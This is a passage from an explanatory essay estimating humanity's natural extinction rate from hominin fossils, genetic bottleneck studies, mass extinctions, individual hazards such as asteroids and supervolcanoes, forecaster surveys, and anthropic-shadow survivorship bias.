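| Robinson, corrected | 970,000 years | 0.71 | 1 in 1.4 million |
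| van Holstein and Foley, uncorrected | 360,000 years | 1.9 | 1 in 520,000 |
| van Holstein and Foley, fossil chance changes every million years | 1.05 million years | 0.66 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| van Holstein and Foley, fossil chance changes over a species' life | 1.25 million years | 0.55 | 1 in 1.8 million |

The corrected figures agree well and bring hominins close to the mammal average. The uncorrected figures differ more because they depend on how many poorly documented species each researcher includes. *Australopithecus sediba*, for example, has an uncorrected duration of zero because its oldest and youngest fossils have the same date.

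Large corrections depend on modelling, however. The Neanderthals' span grows from 90,000 years to about 830,000, and the 95% interval for their origin runs from 390,000 to 1.3 million years ago. The formula also introduces error, because it assumes a constant extinction risk. In the first corrected dataset, the mean duration is 1.03 million years, almost the same as the median, but a constant risk would make the mean about 1.5 million. Dividing 1 by the dataset's mean gives a rate of about 1 in a million a year instead of 1 in 1.5 million. Sixteen species are too few to settle which rate is better.

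The corrected dates also help show whether a species died out or evolved into one with a different name. On the conventional dates, *Australopithecus anamensis* ended 3.9 million years ago and *Australopithecus afarensis* began 3.7 million years ago, which looks like one species turning into the other. On the corrected dates, they overlapped for at least 350,000 years, so *A. anamensis* lived on beside its presumed descendant and its end was probably a real extinction.

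Judging by the hominin record, the survival of *Homo sapiens* to date looks unremarkable. At an extinction risk of 1 in 1.4 million a year, a species has about an 87% chance of surviving 200,000 years. On the first set of corrected dates, 13 of the 16 extinct hominin species lasted longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far.

### Extinctions that our species may have caused

Extinctions of other hominins do not belong in a natural rate if our own ancestors caused them, and the timing suggests they may have. Four other species in the dataset (*Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis*, *Homo floresiensis* and the Neanderthals) all disappeared within roughly the last 100,000 years. Five species over 100,000 years amount to at most 500,000 species-years, so at 1 E/MSY we would expect at most half an extinction in that time, but four occurred.

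van Holstein and Foley found a pattern that fits replacement by a competitor. In most groups of animals where extinction is linked to the number of species, it speeds up as species become more numerous. In *Homo* it slowed down, and more than 99% of the estimates in both corrected models pointed that way. Their first explanation is that one innovative species, such as *Homo sapiens*, replaced several others at about the same time. But they did not test climate against competition directly, and they accept that a cluster of climate-driven extinctions could have produced the same statistics.

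There is little direct evidence of how the replacement happened, even for the Neanderthals. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* estimates how long they and *Homo sapiens* overlapped in France and northern Spain, but the dates are consistent with violence, competition for food, disease, interbreeding or a mixture of these.

Whether *Homo sapiens* caused the four recent extinctions makes only a modest difference to the natural rate. On the first set of corrected dates, the 16 extinct species and our own account for 16.8 million species-years, so 16 extinctions give a rate of 0.95 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). If *Homo sapiens* caused all four recent extinctions, the remaining 12 give 0.72 E/MSY. This lowers the natural rate by a quarter, from about 1 in a million a year to 1 in 1.4 million.

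### The disputed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

A near-extinction in our own ancestry would be more direct evidence than the fate of other species. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported one in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. From the genomes of 3,154 living people, they concluded that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The total population would have been larger, since it includes children and anyone else who left no descendants. Taub (2024), in *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?*, puts the fall at about 98.7% of the ancestral population.

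Their method, FitCoal, starts by counting how many of the sampled genomes carry each genetic variant. A population's past size affects how many variants are rare and how many are common, so FitCoal searches for the history of sizes that best predicts the counts. Hu and colleagues also pointed to a gap in the African and Eurasian fossil record at about the right time. An earlier study, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, had estimated that the population fell from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago, though it assumed a single sudden drop and then estimated the date.

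Archaeologists doubted the bottleneck from the start. Nick Ashton of the British Museum notes in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* that many sites in Africa and Eurasia date from the period. Any population crash must therefore have been local or brief, or have spared other human populations. Some of those populations may not have been our ancestors, so our line could have nearly died out while other humans survived.

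The genetic objections are more serious. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, point out that the signal of a crash appears in African genomes but not in others. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, and the most distant African groups separated from each other less than 400,000 years ago. People everywhere therefore had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago, so a real crash should have left a signal in all their genomes.

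Deng and colleagues then found a smooth population history, with a mild decline instead of a crash, that predicts almost the same variant counts as the bottleneck. They simulated 216 stretches of DNA from this history, each 100 million letters long, and gave the data to two established methods, Relate and MSMC2. Both recovered roughly the right history. FitCoal reported a sharp, severe bottleneck that was not there, even though they had given it the exact expected counts with no random noise. The test does not rule out a bottleneck, but it means FitCoal would probably report one whether or not it happened.

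Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the real data worse than one without it. In Taub's article, the Cambridge geneticist Aylwyn Scally gives a more general reason for doubt. Most of the genetic lineages of living people merge into common ancestors within the last several hundred thousand years, so present-day DNA holds very little information about anything earlier than about 200,000 years ago. An earlier paper, *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data*, found an older bottleneck 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago (1.5 to 2 million years at 25 years a generation) and described it as a likely artefact of the calculation.

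Most of these methods also treat our ancestors as one well-mixed population, but groups that seldom interbred can leave the same pattern in DNA as a single population that shrank and grew. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) presents a method that can tell these cases apart by using how ancestry changes along a genome. In its best fit, two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again around 300,000 years ago, with one contributing about 80% of our ancestry and the other 20%.

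Their model also contains a bottleneck, but a much earlier one, just after the split and only in the population that contributed the 80%. The model fit the data less well without it. The other population had an estimated size of about 39,200, so humans as a whole were not reduced to a small group.

The apparent population crash 900,000 years ago now looks more likely to be an artefact than a real event. Even if it were real, it would be compatible with the extinction rates from fossils. If half of all such crashes end in extinction, one survived crash in the 2 million years of *Homo* would suggest, very roughly, one fatal crash every 2 million years, which is about the rate the hominin record implies.

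### What mass extinctions add

Mass extinctions are too rare for us to learn much about them from the human record. Palaeontologists recognise five major ones in the past 541 million years, or one every 108 million years on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give a count that includes 13 lesser events, for a total of 18, or one every 30 million years. Even at the higher rate, the chance of one occurring in any given 200,000 years would be less than 1%.

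These figures are frequencies of events, and a mass extinction does not kill every species, so 1 in 30 million is a ceiling on the yearly risk to humans from disasters of this kind, provided that the count is complete. Such disasters play only a small part in ordinary extinction. Even if each of the 18 were certain to kill a given mammal species, they would account for only a twelfth of Foote and Raup's rate of 0.4 E/MSY. The other extinctions come from causes such as gradual changes in the environment, evolutionary arms races and competition with neighbouring species.

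### Whether humans are typical mammals

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that *Homo sapiens* may be at lower risk than a typical mammal, because a wide range, a large population and a varied diet all protect a species. But humans are also large and breed slowly, and species with these traits sometimes die out more often. Nobody has estimated the net effect for humans. Published rates for primates, possibly a fairer comparison, are 0.219 to 0.359 E/MSY. These are a little lower than the fossil figures for mammals, but they come from DNA trees and are open to Rabosky's objection.

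The mammal and hominin extinction rates are probably too high for present-day humans. A few tens of thousands of people in Africa 200,000 years ago were probably about as exposed to drought, rivals and local disease as other large mammals, so the hominin rates, around 1 in 1 to 2 million a year, are a fair comparison for them. Today eight billion people live across six continents, and a regional drought or local rival can no longer end the species.

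A large population and wide range protect a species less against a hazard that strikes the whole planet, so the frequency of mass extinctions is a more relevant guide to such hazards. A typical mammal species, at 0.4 E/MSY, has a 0.004% chance of dying out each century, while a mass extinction rate of 1 in 30 million a year comes to about 0.0003% a century. Counting only the five major events gives 1 in 108 million a year, close to the 1 in 100 million that Russell offered for AI.

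The mass-extinction figure does not cover the whole natural rate either, because it leaves out anything that would kill humans and spare most other species. A new disease confined to people, for example, would appear in the fossil record only as the disappearance of one primate species.

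## What the record of known hazards shows

Counting mass extinctions shows how often global disasters happen, but not how dangerous each kind would be to humans. Researchers can instead take hazards one at a time. For each, they multiply how often it happens by the chance that one event kills everybody, and then add the products:

natural rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here f is the yearly frequency of a hazard and p is its lethality, the probability that a single event leads to human extinction. A type of eruption that happens once in a million years and has a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity adds 1 in 100 million to the yearly risk of extinction. Adding the risks from different hazards works because two such disasters almost never happen in the same year.

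The evidence is much better for f than for p. Craters, ash layers and telescope surveys help us estimate how often hazards occur. But nothing has ever killed every human, so p has to come from computer models, analogies and judgement. Because p cannot exceed 1, a hazard cannot contribute more to the extinction rate than its own frequency.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used only these ceilings. They listed published frequencies to check whether any hazard occurs too often to be consistent with their survival bounds. The table compares their 2019 list with newer or competing figures. The newer asteroid figures come from *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids that pass near Earth.

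| Hazard | Average interval, 2019 list | Newer or competing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km | 500,000 years | 570,000 to 660,000 years |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 6 million years | about 33 million years |
| Eruption over 1,000 cubic km | 1.1 million years | 17,000 years (also in the 2019 list) |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 20 to 30 million years |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 250 to 500 million years for all nearby stellar explosions |
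| Supernova | 100 million years | as above |

### Asteroids

Among known hazards, asteroid impacts have the best-established frequency. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that about 830 near-Earth asteroids are more than 1 km across, and each has roughly a 0.2% chance of hitting Earth in a million years. That makes about 1.6 impacts per million years.

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimated how often asteroids over 140 m hit Earth. They simulated five million asteroids for 150 years and counted three collisions. Scaled to the estimated 22,800 real asteroids of that size, this gives one impact every 11,000 years, compared with one every 19,000 to 24,000 years in *NEOMOD 3*. A difference of about a factor of two is good agreement for a sample of only three collisions. A 1958 estimate was one every 22,000 years.

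The estimate for larger asteroids has changed more. The 6-million-year interval between impacts of 5 km asteroids dates from 1994, and the new model implies that such impacts are less than a fifth as frequent. Asteroids of 10 km, about the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, are usually estimated to hit once every 100 million years. Extending the model's trend from 1 km and 5 km gives about one every 180 million years, which is consistent with the usual estimate given how few such impacts there have been.

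These are long-run averages. The risk over the next century is lower, because astronomers have found 90 to 95% of near-Earth objects of 1 km or more (Deam, Devillepoix and colleagues, 2025, *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors*). None of the known objects has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. If only the undiscovered 5 to 10% pose a risk, the chance of an impact over 1 km this century is between about 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 130,000. Ord's figure in *The Precipice* is 1 in 120,000. The geological average and the estimate that accounts for what astronomers now know are both defensible values for the asteroid rate, but they differ by a factor of ten to twenty.

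Finding a very large asteroid on course for Earth might not help much. No method yet devised would work on one big enough to cause extinction, according to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's notes on Ord's book in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020). NASA's DART spacecraft changed the speed of a 150 m asteroid by 2.6 mm per second, and a similar mission might deflect an object of that size given years of warning.

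The lethality of asteroids is much less certain than their frequency. A large impact could cause fires and acid rain and throw up enough dust to stop photosynthesis. Toon and colleagues estimated in 1997 that impacts severe enough to significantly disrupt photosynthesis happen about every 15 million years. Some researchers doubt that a 1 km asteroid would cause even a global catastrophe. Nugent and colleagues point out that there is little data to check models of global effects against, so researchers rely on past impacts, eruptions and nuclear tests. Ord thinks that another impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would threaten human extinction, while others expect some human populations to survive it. I don't know of any evidence that could settle whether the chance that a 10 km asteroid would cause human extinction is nearer 10% or 90%.

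### Supervolcanoes

The total depends most on supervolcanoes, which throw out more than 1,000 cubic km of material, because they may erupt far more often than large asteroids strike. In 2004, Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer estimated an interval of 1.1 million years between these eruptions. Rougier and colleagues' 2018 estimate was 17,000 years, which would make the eruptions about 65 times as frequent.

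The gap arises mainly because the studies treated eruptions missing from the record differently. Erosion and later deposits can hide an eruption, so counting only the deposits that geologists have found and dated gives too low a total. Rougier and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for this. Such corrections are uncertain, and for eruptions as large as Toba, the biggest of the past 2 million years, their estimates range from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million.

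Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the 17,000-year interval between super-eruptions breaks their loosest bound on the yearly risk of extinction, 1 in 14,000. This is a mistake, since 1 in 17,000 is slightly lower. The eruption rate is about five times their bound of 1 in 87,000, but it conflicts with that bound only if super-eruptions usually kill everyone.

The survival record also limits how lethal super-eruptions can be. If the whole natural extinction rate is below 1 in 87,000 a year, and super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years, at most 17,000/87,000 of them, or about 20%, can be fatal to our species. The genus bound of 1 in 870,000 would cut this to 2%. But if the true interval is 1.1 million years, neither bound limits their lethality, because humans may have lived through too few eruptions. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause human extinction, so the true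 lethality may be far below 2%.

### Toba as a test

Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago. If that eruption had nearly wiped out our ancestors, it would be reasonable to think that another of its size might drive humans extinct. Stanley Ambrose argued in 1998 that the human population crashed at about that time, and linked the crash to a volcanic winter, which is cooling caused by volcanic particles in the upper atmosphere blocking sunlight.

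Later evidence has mostly gone against him:

- Lane and colleagues (2013) studied Toba ash in the sediments of Lake Malawi and found no sign of a volcanic winter in East Africa.
- Smith and colleagues (2018) found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption.
- Most of the great apes show no genetic sign of a population crash at the time. The possible exceptions are eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans, and the orangutans lived on the same island as the volcano.

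This evidence doesn't rule out a short disaster. Some of the climate records average over decades, so they could miss a few terrible years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also accept that a population could have collapsed and recovered quickly without leaving a trace at the archaeological sites.

Survival alone is weak evidence about the chance that an eruption like Toba would kill everyone. If every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand, surviving one eruption lowers the average estimate only from 1/2 to 1/3, by the same rule of Laplace's that gave 1 in 200,000 for humanity's survival. The lack of a clear population crash is stronger evidence. If such eruptions had a 10% chance of killing everyone, even those that humanity survived would probably kill most people, and we might expect to see signs of that in genes and at archaeological sites. A chance above 10% is therefore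 hard to believe for similar eruptions, but we can't tell from Toba whether it is 1% or 1 in 10,000.

The Toba eruption is a poorer guide to the risk of famine than to the risk of extinction, because most people now depend on harvests that a volcanic winter could ruin. But even a vast famine would fall far short of extinction.

### Flood basalts and exploding stars

A flood basalt is a series of enormous lava flows that can last hundreds of thousands of years. Flood basalts have the strongest link to mass extinctions, and geologists think they played a significant part in three of the five major ones, at the ends of the Permian, Triassic and Cretaceous periods. All three happened within roughly the last 250 million years. At a rate of one every 32 million years, about eight flood basalts would have occurred in that time, so around three in eight coincided with a major extinction.

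That is a poor guide to p for humans. People would have many generations to adapt, but they would have to keep adapting, possibly for longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed, so any figure for the chance that they would fail is a guess.

Gamma-ray bursts are intense flashes of radiation, and supernovae are exploding stars. Either could destroy much of the ozone layer if it happened close enough to Earth, exposing life to more ultraviolet light. In 2004 Melott and colleagues asked whether a gamma-ray burst started the mass extinction at the end of the Ordovician period, but nobody has confirmed that one did. These stellar hazards are the rarest on the list apart from vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that nothing could survive. Even if every one wiped out humanity, together they would add only about 1 in 63 million a year to the risk of extinction.

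### Natural pandemics

Disease fits the formula badly, because no known epidemic has come close to killing everyone. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 1% to 6% of the world's population. The Black Death killed 25% to 50% of Europeans, and diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed up to 90% of the people there. To estimate p, a forecaster has to extrapolate from 90% of one hemisphere's population to 100% of the world's. The last few per cent would be the hardest to kill, because they would include the most isolated people and those with some immunity.

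In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord gives another reason for doubt. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host benefits a pathogen only if it helps the pathogen spread. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and I know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

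Ord nevertheless puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, or about 1 in a million a year. He starts from the survival argument rather than multiplying a frequency by a lethality. In his view, that argument means total natural risk can't be much above 1 in 10,000 per century. He then considers whether modern life has made pandemics more or less dangerous. Travel spreads disease faster, but people now have antibiotics, quarantine and the germ theory of disease, and live in many more places. He is unsure how these balance out and keeps roughly the same figure. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he does not class these pandemics as a natural risk, because society has changed them so much.

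### Adding up the hazards

Asteroids over 5 km, flood basalts, gamma-ray bursts and supernovae together occur about once every 13 million years, so they can't cause extinctions more often than that. The total extinction rate depends on how lethal these events are and on which supervolcano figure is right. The table gives totals under three sets of assumptions. These are illustrations calculated from the frequencies above, not published estimates.

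| Lethality of asteroids, flood basalts and stellar explosions | Super-eruptions | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | every 17,000 years, 1% lethal | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 10% | every 17,000 years, 0.1% lethal | 1 in 15 million |
| 1% | every 1.1 million years, 0.1% lethal | 1 in 600 million |

All three rows are compatible with the evidence, and the highest total is 400 times the lowest. None of the totals includes disease. In the first two rows, supervolcanoes account for almost 90% of the risk, so better asteroid surveys would barely change the totals. Knowing whether one super-eruption in a hundred or one in a thousand could end the species would change them much more.

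Combining published estimates still leaves a wide range, because the result depends on how they are averaged. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects estimates of the chance that various known threats will kill everyone within 50 years, as a starting point for thinking about advanced AI. The list includes asteroids, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, but also bioterrorism, so it is not purely natural. The weighted arithmetic mean is 0.0054% over 50 years, or about 1 in 930,000 a year. The weighted geometric mean, which gives less influence to the highest estimates, is about 15 times lower, at 0.00037%, or about 1 in 14 million a year. Both figures are averages over threats, so they understate the total risk from all of them.

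### What forecasters have concluded

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that natural hazards together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, or about 1 in a million per year. Almost all of this risk comes from supervolcanoes, which he considers about 100 times as risky as asteroids and comets. He puts the risk from stellar explosions at 1 in a billion per century. His definition of existential catastrophe includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so his figure for extinction alone would presumably be lower.

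Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* doubts that anyone can be that precise, and suggests that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude may be appropriate even after years of research. I agree about supervolcanoes, since published estimates of their frequency differ by a factor of 65, and the extinction risk also depends on a guess about their lethality.

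His total of 1 in a million also depends on the survival evidence, because he uses the survival record as a limit on natural risk. Its closeness to the genus bound of 1 in 870,000 is therefore not independent confirmation.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with a larger group from June to October 2022. The group included 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked alone at first, then in teams, where they discussed their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

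The median superforecaster gave a 0.05% chance that a natural disaster would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, or about 1 in 156,000 a year. The risk of extinction should be lower still. The 0.05% excludes disease. For natural pathogens, the median estimate for a catastrophe on the same scale was 1%, twenty times as high.

If super-eruptions happen on average once every 17,000 years, the chance of one before 2100 is about 0.46%, nine times the superforecasters' 0.05% estimate for all natural disasters other than disease. They must therefore have believed either that such eruptions are rarer or that most would kill fewer than one person in ten. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, and 9 of 159 forecasters put the chance of this happening through natural causes other than disease at exactly zero. That is too low,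 because a large enough asteroid could cause extinction.

A recent academic review of extinction causes also concludes that extinction from natural hazards is extremely unlikely, but it does not give its own estimate of the total probability.

### All the candidate rates together

The table sets the hazard method beside the results from human survival and from fossils.

| Evidence | Yearly rate | Kind of figure |
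|---|---|---|
| Survival of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 14,000 | Upper bound, near certain |
| Survival of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 | Upper bound, modest confidence |
| Survival of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | Upper bound, if the genus counts as one survivor |
| Survival with a prior even over orders of magnitude | 1 in 5.8 million to 1 in 19 million | Middle estimate, mostly set by the prior |
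| Mammal fossils, per species | 1 in 560,000 to 1 in 2.5 million | Estimate for a typical species |
| Hominin fossils, corrected | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 1.8 million | Estimate for our extinct relatives |
| Mammal DNA | 1 in 43 million | Estimate by a disputed method |
| Mass extinctions | 1 in 30 million to 1 in 108 million | Frequency of the events |
| Ord's natural total | 1 in a million | Judgement, includes permanent collapse |
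| Known hazards added up | 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 600 million | Illustration with guessed lethality |
| 10 km asteroids alone, if one in ten is fatal | 1 in a billion | Illustration for a single hazard |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 70,000. Some of this gap does not reflect disagreement, because the first three rows are limits and the last covers only one hazard. Without those four rows, the figures still range from 1 in 560,000 to 1 in 600 million, a factor of about 1,000.

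The hazard method tends to give lower figures than the fossil record because it leaves out the ordinary causes of most fossil extinctions, such as slow environmental change and competition. Humans are now better protected from those causes, so part of the difference is a real gain in safety, but part of it exists only because the method leaves them out.

Nobody can be sure the list is complete. In the 1960s, scientists first learned that a large asteroid may once have hit Earth and first detected signs of gamma-ray bursts, so a list compiled in 1950 would have left out both. Ord sees no particular sign that researchers are running out of new hazards to find. Nugent and colleagues can't entirely rule out that asteroid surveys are missing a class of objects from other solar systems.

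An unknown natural hazard could pose a greater extinction risk than all the known ones combined. If one killed off species like ours at a rate of 1 in a million a year, we could not detect it from the survival record, but that would be 15 times the combined rate for the known hazards under the middle set of assumptions.

Adding up hazards separately also leaves out their combined effects. When the asteroid struck at the end of the Cretaceous, flood basalt eruptions in India were already putting life under stress, and the two together may have killed more species than either would have alone. For all these reasons, a sum of known hazards is a poor estimate of the natural rate, and a single hazard is a worse one. The "asteroid test" for artificial risks nevertheless uses only large asteroid impacts.

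## Why survivors may underestimate natural risk

If an eruption had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to find its ash, so the past may look safer than it was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because data can come only from places where observers exist. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates of natural risk based on past frequencies are too low because catastrophes that would have prevented observers from existing are hidden in an "anthropic shadow".

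### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of treating survivors as typical of everyone who faced a danger. A well-known example comes from the Second World War, when the US military wanted to add armour where returning planes had the most holes. The mathematician Abraham Wald assumed that enemy fire hit all parts of a plane about equally. If so, the parts with few holes were the vulnerable ones, because planes hit there had mostly not returned.

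Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found little evidence for the more dramatic versions of the story, in which Wald tells the military to armour the engines. But Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later described the reasoning, and the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted Wald's wartime memoranda as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980).

In one example from the memoranda, 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return, 60 of them damaged. All 60 survived their hits, so anyone who looked only at returning planes would conclude that hits were harmless. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down the 20 missing planes and that every hit was equally dangerous. On those assumptions, each hit had about a 15% chance of downing a plane.

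Wald could work this out because he knew how many planes had taken off. To do the same for natural disasters, we would need to know how many planets like ours once had life and how many lost it, but we have the record of only one planet, where life survived.

### The toy model

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, first worked out the size of the effect in a simple case. He was replying to supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, who argue that Earth had enough catastrophe to make room for new kinds of animal but too little to end complex life. They infer that intelligent life must be rare elsewhere.

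Ćirković replies that observers will find a survivable past on their own planet, whatever is normal on others. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was 10 to 20 km across. On his account, a much smaller or larger one would have led to a world without humans, so humans were bound to find an impact of roughly that size in their past.

His model, which the 2010 paper repeats with the same letters, has one possible catastrophe in a fixed period of the past. The catastrophe happens with probability P. If it happens, humans survive it with probability Q, and if it doesn't, they exist today for certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that humans exist now, is:

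PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The top line is the chance that the catastrophe happened and humans survived it. The bottom line is the total chance that humans exist, with or without a catastrophe. Both papers divide P by this probability to get an overconfidence factor, η:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

A factor of 1 means no distortion. Both papers use the example of P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

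- On 500 there is no catastrophe, and all 500 have observers today.
- On the other 500 there is a catastrophe, and observers survive on 50 of them.

Of the 550 planets with observers, 50 (9%) have the catastrophe in their past. The true chance was 50%, so the frequency among planets with observers is too low by a factor of 5.5.

Ćirković chose P = 0.5 to represent an even chance of an eruption like Toba in a million years of human evolution. The numbers in the example are not estimates for a real hazard. Still, humanity would not have needed to be very lucky to survive in this example. A 45% chance of extinction in a million years is about 1 in 1.7 million a year, which is well below all the survival bounds and close to the rates for extinct hominins.

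The model assumes a known P and calculates what observers will find. Real observers must instead estimate P from what they have found. Ćirković and colleagues apply the model's result to this second problem when they write that the actual probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this step is a mistake.

### More severe disasters

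The table shows the factor for other values of P and Q.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | P = 50% | P = 10% | P = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 51 | 90 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 501 | 900 | 990 |

The record understates the probability of rarer catastrophes by a larger factor, but that factor never exceeds 1/Q, where Q is the observers' chance of surviving the catastrophe. If Q is 90%, the true probability is at most 11% higher than the estimate from the record. The record can understate the probability tenfold only if the catastrophe kills everyone at least nine times out of ten.

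As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Suppose a hazard has a 99% chance of striking in each million years and always kills everyone. After a million years, one planet in a hundred still has observers, and their records look exactly like those of a planet where the hazard doesn't exist. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that we should have "no confidence" in probabilities based on the historical record for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

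The 2010 paper also sketches a version with several possible disasters in a row. With four periods and the same P and Q in each, 9% of planets still have observers at the end. Of those planets, 68% have had no disaster, compared with 6% of all the original planets. Most survivors would therefore find no past disasters, even though each period had an even chance of one.

Survivors who find disasters in their past learn something about how deadly that kind of disaster is. The paper starts by assuming that every level of lethality is equally plausible, so learning that they survived two disasters lowers their average estimate of lethality from 1/2 to 1/4. The estimate stays at 1/2 for people who have never been through a disaster, because they have no evidence about how dangerous one would be.

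### More recent disasters

The shadow also depends on when a disaster happened, because life needs time to recover. Bodies hundreds of kilometres across hit the young Earth and may have repeatedly melted its crust, yet observers evolved some 4 billion years later. The much smaller impact 66 million years ago left mammals plenty of time to evolve into humans. But as Ćirković (2008) points out in *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, we could never find traces of a 20 km asteroid that struck within the last million years, because we wouldn't exist if one had.

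Ćirković and colleagues draw this as a diagram of severity against time, divided by a diagonal boundary. Only disasters below the boundary are compatible with observers existing today. The closer a disaster is to the present, the less severe it has to be to fall above the boundary. They put an impact by a 100 km object above it at any point in the last 545 million years or so.

They illustrate the delay with a half-serious suggestion that some dinosaurs might have evolved intelligence. If they had, the asteroid would have killed every observer alive at the time and probably made the planet unsuitable for new ones for millions of years. Estimates of how long life takes to recover from a mass extinction reach tens of millions of years.

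This kind of boundary applies only to the past. If a 20 km asteroid had hit Earth last year, we would not be here to notice, but one could still hit next year.

Erosion hides old events, particularly small ones, while the anthropic shadow hides recent and severe ones, so correcting the record for erosion does not correct for the shadow.

### Which records the argument affects

Ćirković and colleagues give three conditions for a hazard estimate to be too low. The hazard must have been able to destroy our species or its ancestors, its frequency must be quite uncertain, and the estimate must come mainly from evidence on Earth. The table applies these conditions to the main kinds of evidence.

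| Evidence | Expected distortion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large, recent impact craters on Earth | Strong | A large enough impact would have left no observers |
| Deposits from the largest eruptions | Possibly strong | The evidence is all on Earth |
| Traces of nearby exploding stars | Weaker | Astronomers can count explosions in other galaxies |
| Telescope surveys of asteroids | Little | They count asteroids that have not hit Earth |
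| Small impacts and eruptions | Almost none | Nearly everyone survives them |
| Craters on the Moon | Almost none | An impact there would not have killed our ancestors |
| Extinctions of other species | Little | Most did not affect whether humans would exist |

The 2010 paper offers some evidence for the shadow from craters. A plot of known craters by size and age has an empty corner where large, recent craters would be, and the only clear outlier is the crater from 66 million years ago. The shadow could explain this pattern, but the corner would probably be empty without it. If a 10 km asteroid hits about once every 100 million years, the chance of a hit in any given million years is only about 1%.

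The Moon could in principle settle the matter, because it has been exposed to similar impacts and erosion there is far slower. In practice, scientists can't yet date large numbers of lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones date from an unusually violent period 4.0 to 3.8 billion years ago. Comparing the sizes of craters on different bodies would avoid the need for dates, but it would give only averages over time and so miss any change in the number of asteroids.

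The argument matters less for asteroids now than it might have when craters were the main evidence. The *NEOMOD 3* frequencies come from surveys of asteroids in space, which the shadow doesn't affect. Ćirković and colleagues accept that such surveys are now more important than craters for estimating the impact hazard, but they leave open a faint possibility that telescopes have missed a population of large, dark objects that shows up only in the cratering record.

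The problem could affect frequency estimates for supervolcanoes more, because they come from deposits on Earth. But the correction would be small unless the eruptions are very lethal. If one super-eruption in ten would end the species, an interval of 17,000 years in the record corresponds to a true interval of 15,300 years. That error is minor compared with the 65-fold gap between the published intervals.

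Palaeontologists can study extinct species such as Neanderthals and *Australopithecus* because those extinctions didn't prevent our own existence, much as Wald could count the planes that never came back. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider the extinction rates of other species, and disasters many millions of years ago, less subject to the bias. This evidence is not completely free of it, because a disaster that killed all mammals would have killed our ancestors too, so it can't appear in the record of any mammal.

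### Hazard records and total survival time

The toy model supports the claim that the record of particular hazards, such as impacts or eruptions, understates how often they happen. That claim is easily confused with a second one, that the total time humanity has survived provides no evidence about how risky nature is. The second claim needs a further assumption.

Suppose a species always needs 200,000 years before it can date fossils. Every species that dates its own fossils will then find that it has survived at least that long. Far fewer species would get that far at a high extinction rate than at a low one, but those that did would find the same minimum age either way. On this argument, their age would not help them decide which rate was right, and the bounds of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 would have no basis.

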